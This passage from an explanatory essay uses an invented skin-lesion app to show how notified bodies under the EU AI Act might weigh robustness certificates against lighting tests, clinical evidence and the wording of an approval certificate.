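A broader objection is that proofs are about symbols, not physical products. To prove that the app won't miss a melanoma, somebody would have to write exact rules for how skin reflects light, how each camera records it and how doctors hold their phones, and then measure the relevant facts in every clinic. Nobody can do that, and even if they could, a doctor would need repeated inspections to know that the phone on the desk matches the one in the theorem.

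Engineers can reply that they don't have to model everything around a product if they design it to depend on less of its surroundings. The skin company could sell a small hood with its own lamp that fits over the phone's camera and rests on the skin. Room lighting would then hardly matter, and the company could measure how much its lamps vary and try to prove a claim about that range. The company would still need tests, because hoods get dirty and doctors lose them, but the proof would cover something that varies in surgeries.

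Supporters of certificates can also fairly reply to Cullen and colleagues that other evidence has most of the same gaps. Testers who fail to fool the app haven't shown that its diagnoses are right or that nobody can steal the model. Cullen and colleagues concede that a limited guarantee can help, but they worry about how people will understand it. Engineers may know its limits, but the managers and doctors who rely on it may not. A notified body can reduce this risk through the way its own reports describe the proof.

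The best answer to Levy and Perl is that a repeatable result can still be irrelevant. The skin company could recompute its certificates repeatedly without learning anything about lamps. Levy and Perl concede that if the range of changes is badly chosen, a certificate would show compliance with a flawed measure rather than actual safety.

An assessor should therefore judge separately whether a result is reliable and whether it is relevant. The sceptics are mostly right about the certificates' relevance to the skin app. Few people have a reason to tamper with a photograph between a doctor's camera and the classifier, but lighting varies from surgery to surgery. The certificates would deserve more weight if patients uploaded their own image files to claim an insurance payment.

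### The outcome for the skin company

Suppose the invented company cooperates, and the assessment turns out like this:

| Point | What the assessor found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file in the public app has the same hash as the file behind the certificates | Confirmed |
| Rounding and resizing | The test script skipped steps that the app performs. The company recomputed its certificates from the numbers that reach the classifier in the app, and the total fell from 310 to 290 | Corrected |
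| Vote counts | A recount for 30 of the 290 photographs agreed with the company's new logs | Confirmed |
| Majority vote | The app skipped the vote in battery-saving mode. The company removed that mode | Corrected |
| Unpredictable noise | The security tester had examined an old version, and repeated the work on the current one | Corrected |
| Headline | "Certified robust" became separate figures: 255 of 400 benign lesions and 35 of 100 melanomas | Corrected |
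| Cost of voting | The app finds 81 of the 100 melanomas with the vote and 82 without it, which could be chance | Open |
| Lamps and phones | All 500 photographs come from two hospitals | Open |

Once the battery-saving mode is removed, the assessor gives no weight to the verifier's proofs in the appendix, even if they are correct. The proofs are about the network without the vote, and the app no longer gives any answers without it.

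The notified body has four possible responses:

- It can accept the proof for a narrow statement, if the claim is true, applies to the product and concerns a real risk.
- It can ask for more evidence, if the company can fill the gap.
- It can run its own tests, if the company's tests are poor or the body has reason to doubt them.
- It can refuse approval, if the system itself fails a requirement. A faulty proof isn't enough for this, because the Act doesn't demand a proof, but a company that invents vote counts gives the assessor reason to doubt the rest of its file.

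The assessor should accept the skin company's proof for the narrow statement. More vote counts would hardly change that statement, and the assessor has already recounted a sample. A tester also attacked the app on 50 of the certified photographs and changed no label within the radius.

The app isn't ready for approval, though, because the company has too little evidence about lamps and phones. The body asks for a further test, as Annex VII allows. The company photographs 120 melanomas in ordinary surgeries with several phones, once under white light and once under the yellowish lamps that some doctors use. The app finds 97 of them under white light but only 78 under the yellowish lamps.

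The company then adds a check that measures the colour of the light and, if necessary, prompts the doctor to retake the photograph with the phone's flash. When the test is repeated, the app finds 95 of the 120. The check doesn't alter the photographs it accepts, so the robustness certificates still apply. The body approves this version, 2.4, on condition that the company reports how often doctors override the check and how many melanomas the app misses in its first year. Whether 95 out of 120 is good enough depends on how many melanomas doctors find without the app, which the company's clinical evidence has to establish.

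The lighting test found a fault that would have harmed patients, and the company fixed it. Work on the certificates led to some useful corrections, especially the removal of the battery-saving mode, but no certificate could have revealed the lamp problem.

### Wording the finding

In the assessment report, the finding about the proof could read:

- Finding: For 290 of 500 test photographs (255 of 400 benign lesions and 35 of 100 melanomas), version 2.4 gives the correct label, and no change of Euclidean size below 0.5 to the numbers entering the classifier switches the majority vote to the other label. The confidence is 99.9 per cent for each photograph. We recounted the votes for 30 photographs and relied on the company's logs for the rest.
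- Use: We count this as evidence of resilience to small alterations of the image file, and of nothing else.
- Conditions: The app must use the majority vote for every answer, with noise that an attacker can't predict. The finding lapses if the company changes the weights, the resizing or the noise.
- Limits: The finding doesn't cover other photographs, poor lighting, blur or a change of camera. It doesn't measure how well the app diagnoses. The app may give no answer for an altered photograph.

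The sentence about the recount shows readers how much the body checked. If a tenth of the 290 results were false, a random recount of 30 would miss them all about 4 per cent of the time. A recount that finds no false results is therefore good evidence, but it isn't the same as checking all 290.

A misleading version might read: "Independent mathematical verification has confirmed that the app is robust, with 58 per cent certified accuracy and 99.9 per cent confidence." Both numbers come from the real finding, but a doctor would probably take the 99.9 per cent as confidence in the app, when it applies to one photograph at a time and covers only chance in the random noise. The sentence also omits the size of the changes and the certified accuracy for melanomas, which is much lower than 58 per cent.

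Even with the careful version, most readers can't tell whether a radius of 0.5 is large or small. Cullen and colleagues point out that users need to know how far apart ordinary inputs are. If two photographs of the same mole, taken seconds apart, typically differ by 0.05 in each colour value, the distance between them is about 19, or nearly 40 times the radius. The report should give that comparison next to the radius.

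### What an approval certificate can tell other people

An approval certificate records that a system meets the legal requirements. The Act doesn't require a system to be "provably robust", so those words don't belong on the certificate's front page. For biometric systems, Annex VII requires the certificate and its annexes to contain all relevant information for evaluating the system's conformity and, where applicable, controlling it in use, so an annex is a good place for the narrow finding and its conditions. Medical device law governs the form of the skin company's certificate. If that form has no room for the finding, the company can put the limits in the instructions for use.

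An approval certificate can easily remain valid after the proof behind it has stopped applying to the system. Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to five years for AI in products such as medical devices and four years for systems in Annex III, though they can be extended after a reassessment. An app updated monthly could go through 60 versions in five years. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by the body's deadline. The provider can appeal the decision.

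A surgery that buys the skin app can infer that a notified body examined a particular version for a particular purpose and found that it met the requirements, but not that the app will work under the surgery's lamps or that every patient's photograph has a robustness certificate. The surgery can infer even less from the CE mark, because many high-risk systems carry it after internal control alone. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, calls the mark a key indicator of conformity but not a test.

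Market surveillance authorities, which supervise products already on sale, don't have to accept the approval certificate without checking it. According to the European Commission, they can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. Under Article 82, they can also require corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. For example, if doctors report that a system misses melanomas under a new kind of lamp, an authority can act even if every robustness certificate is correct.

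The narrow finding can also help an authority when somebody reports that a slightly altered photograph fooled the app. The authority can take one of the 290 certified photographs, make a similar change inside the radius and see whether the label switches. A vague statement that the app is robust would not allow such a definite test. To make this test possible, the company has to keep the photographs, the vote counts and the exact version of the app.

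### Who gains from a proof

Providers generally choose and pay the notified body that assesses them, so a strict body may lose customers. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Union has weakened this incentive to be lenient by having the Commission entrust the assessments to a notified body.

Article 45 of the Act, as reproduced on the unofficial site SpringLex, requires a notified body to tell others that assess the same types of system about issues behind its negative results. A company that fails with one body therefore can't assume the next will be unaware of the failure. But if the company only asks how a body treats proofs, then applies elsewhere because it dislikes the answer, there is no negative result to share.

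Proofs can also influence an honest assessor too much. Someone who has spent three weeks understanding a theorem may be reluctant to write that it hardly affects the decision. The bottlenecks that Team-NB expects could make this worse, because a busy assessor may welcome a precise number in a file full of descriptions. Assessors can reduce this risk by writing down, before they open the proof, what evidence the approval needs and which part of it a proof could supply.

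If notified bodies demanded proofs, they could push companies towards worse products. Cullen and colleagues note that methods for exact proofs require changes to training, limit the design of the network and need more time and memory as it grows. Verifiers can now prove some claims about very large image classifiers, but small and simple ones are still generally easier to verify. Suppose a company has a small classifier that finds 78 of 100 melanomas and comes with proofs, and a large one that finds 88 and has none. A body that insisted on proofs would steer the company towards the small one. This would provide protection against an attack that might never happen, but doctors who relied on the small classifier would miss ten more melanomas in every 100.

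Requiring randomized smoothing would favour small models less. But if voting had reduced the number of melanomas the skin app detected from 82 to 72, the company would probably have done better to drop both the vote and the robustness claim that depended on it.

Requiring statistical certificates of a low failure rate could exclude good models too. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their inequality is so cautious that developers might have to abandon a sufficiently safe model. With that inequality, a company needs about 23,000 independent tests without a failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. With an exact calculation, it needs only 459. For a limit of one in a billion, it needs about 2.3 billion billion tests with the inequality and 4.6 billion with the exact calculation.

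A notified body can tell every provider in advance that a sound proof will replace most of the attack tests for the changes it covers, but will not replace any other evidence. This saves some testing for companies whose models suit a proof, and other companies can still win approval with ordinary tests. Giving proofs no credit would discourage companies from producing them, even for products that face a real threat of tampering.
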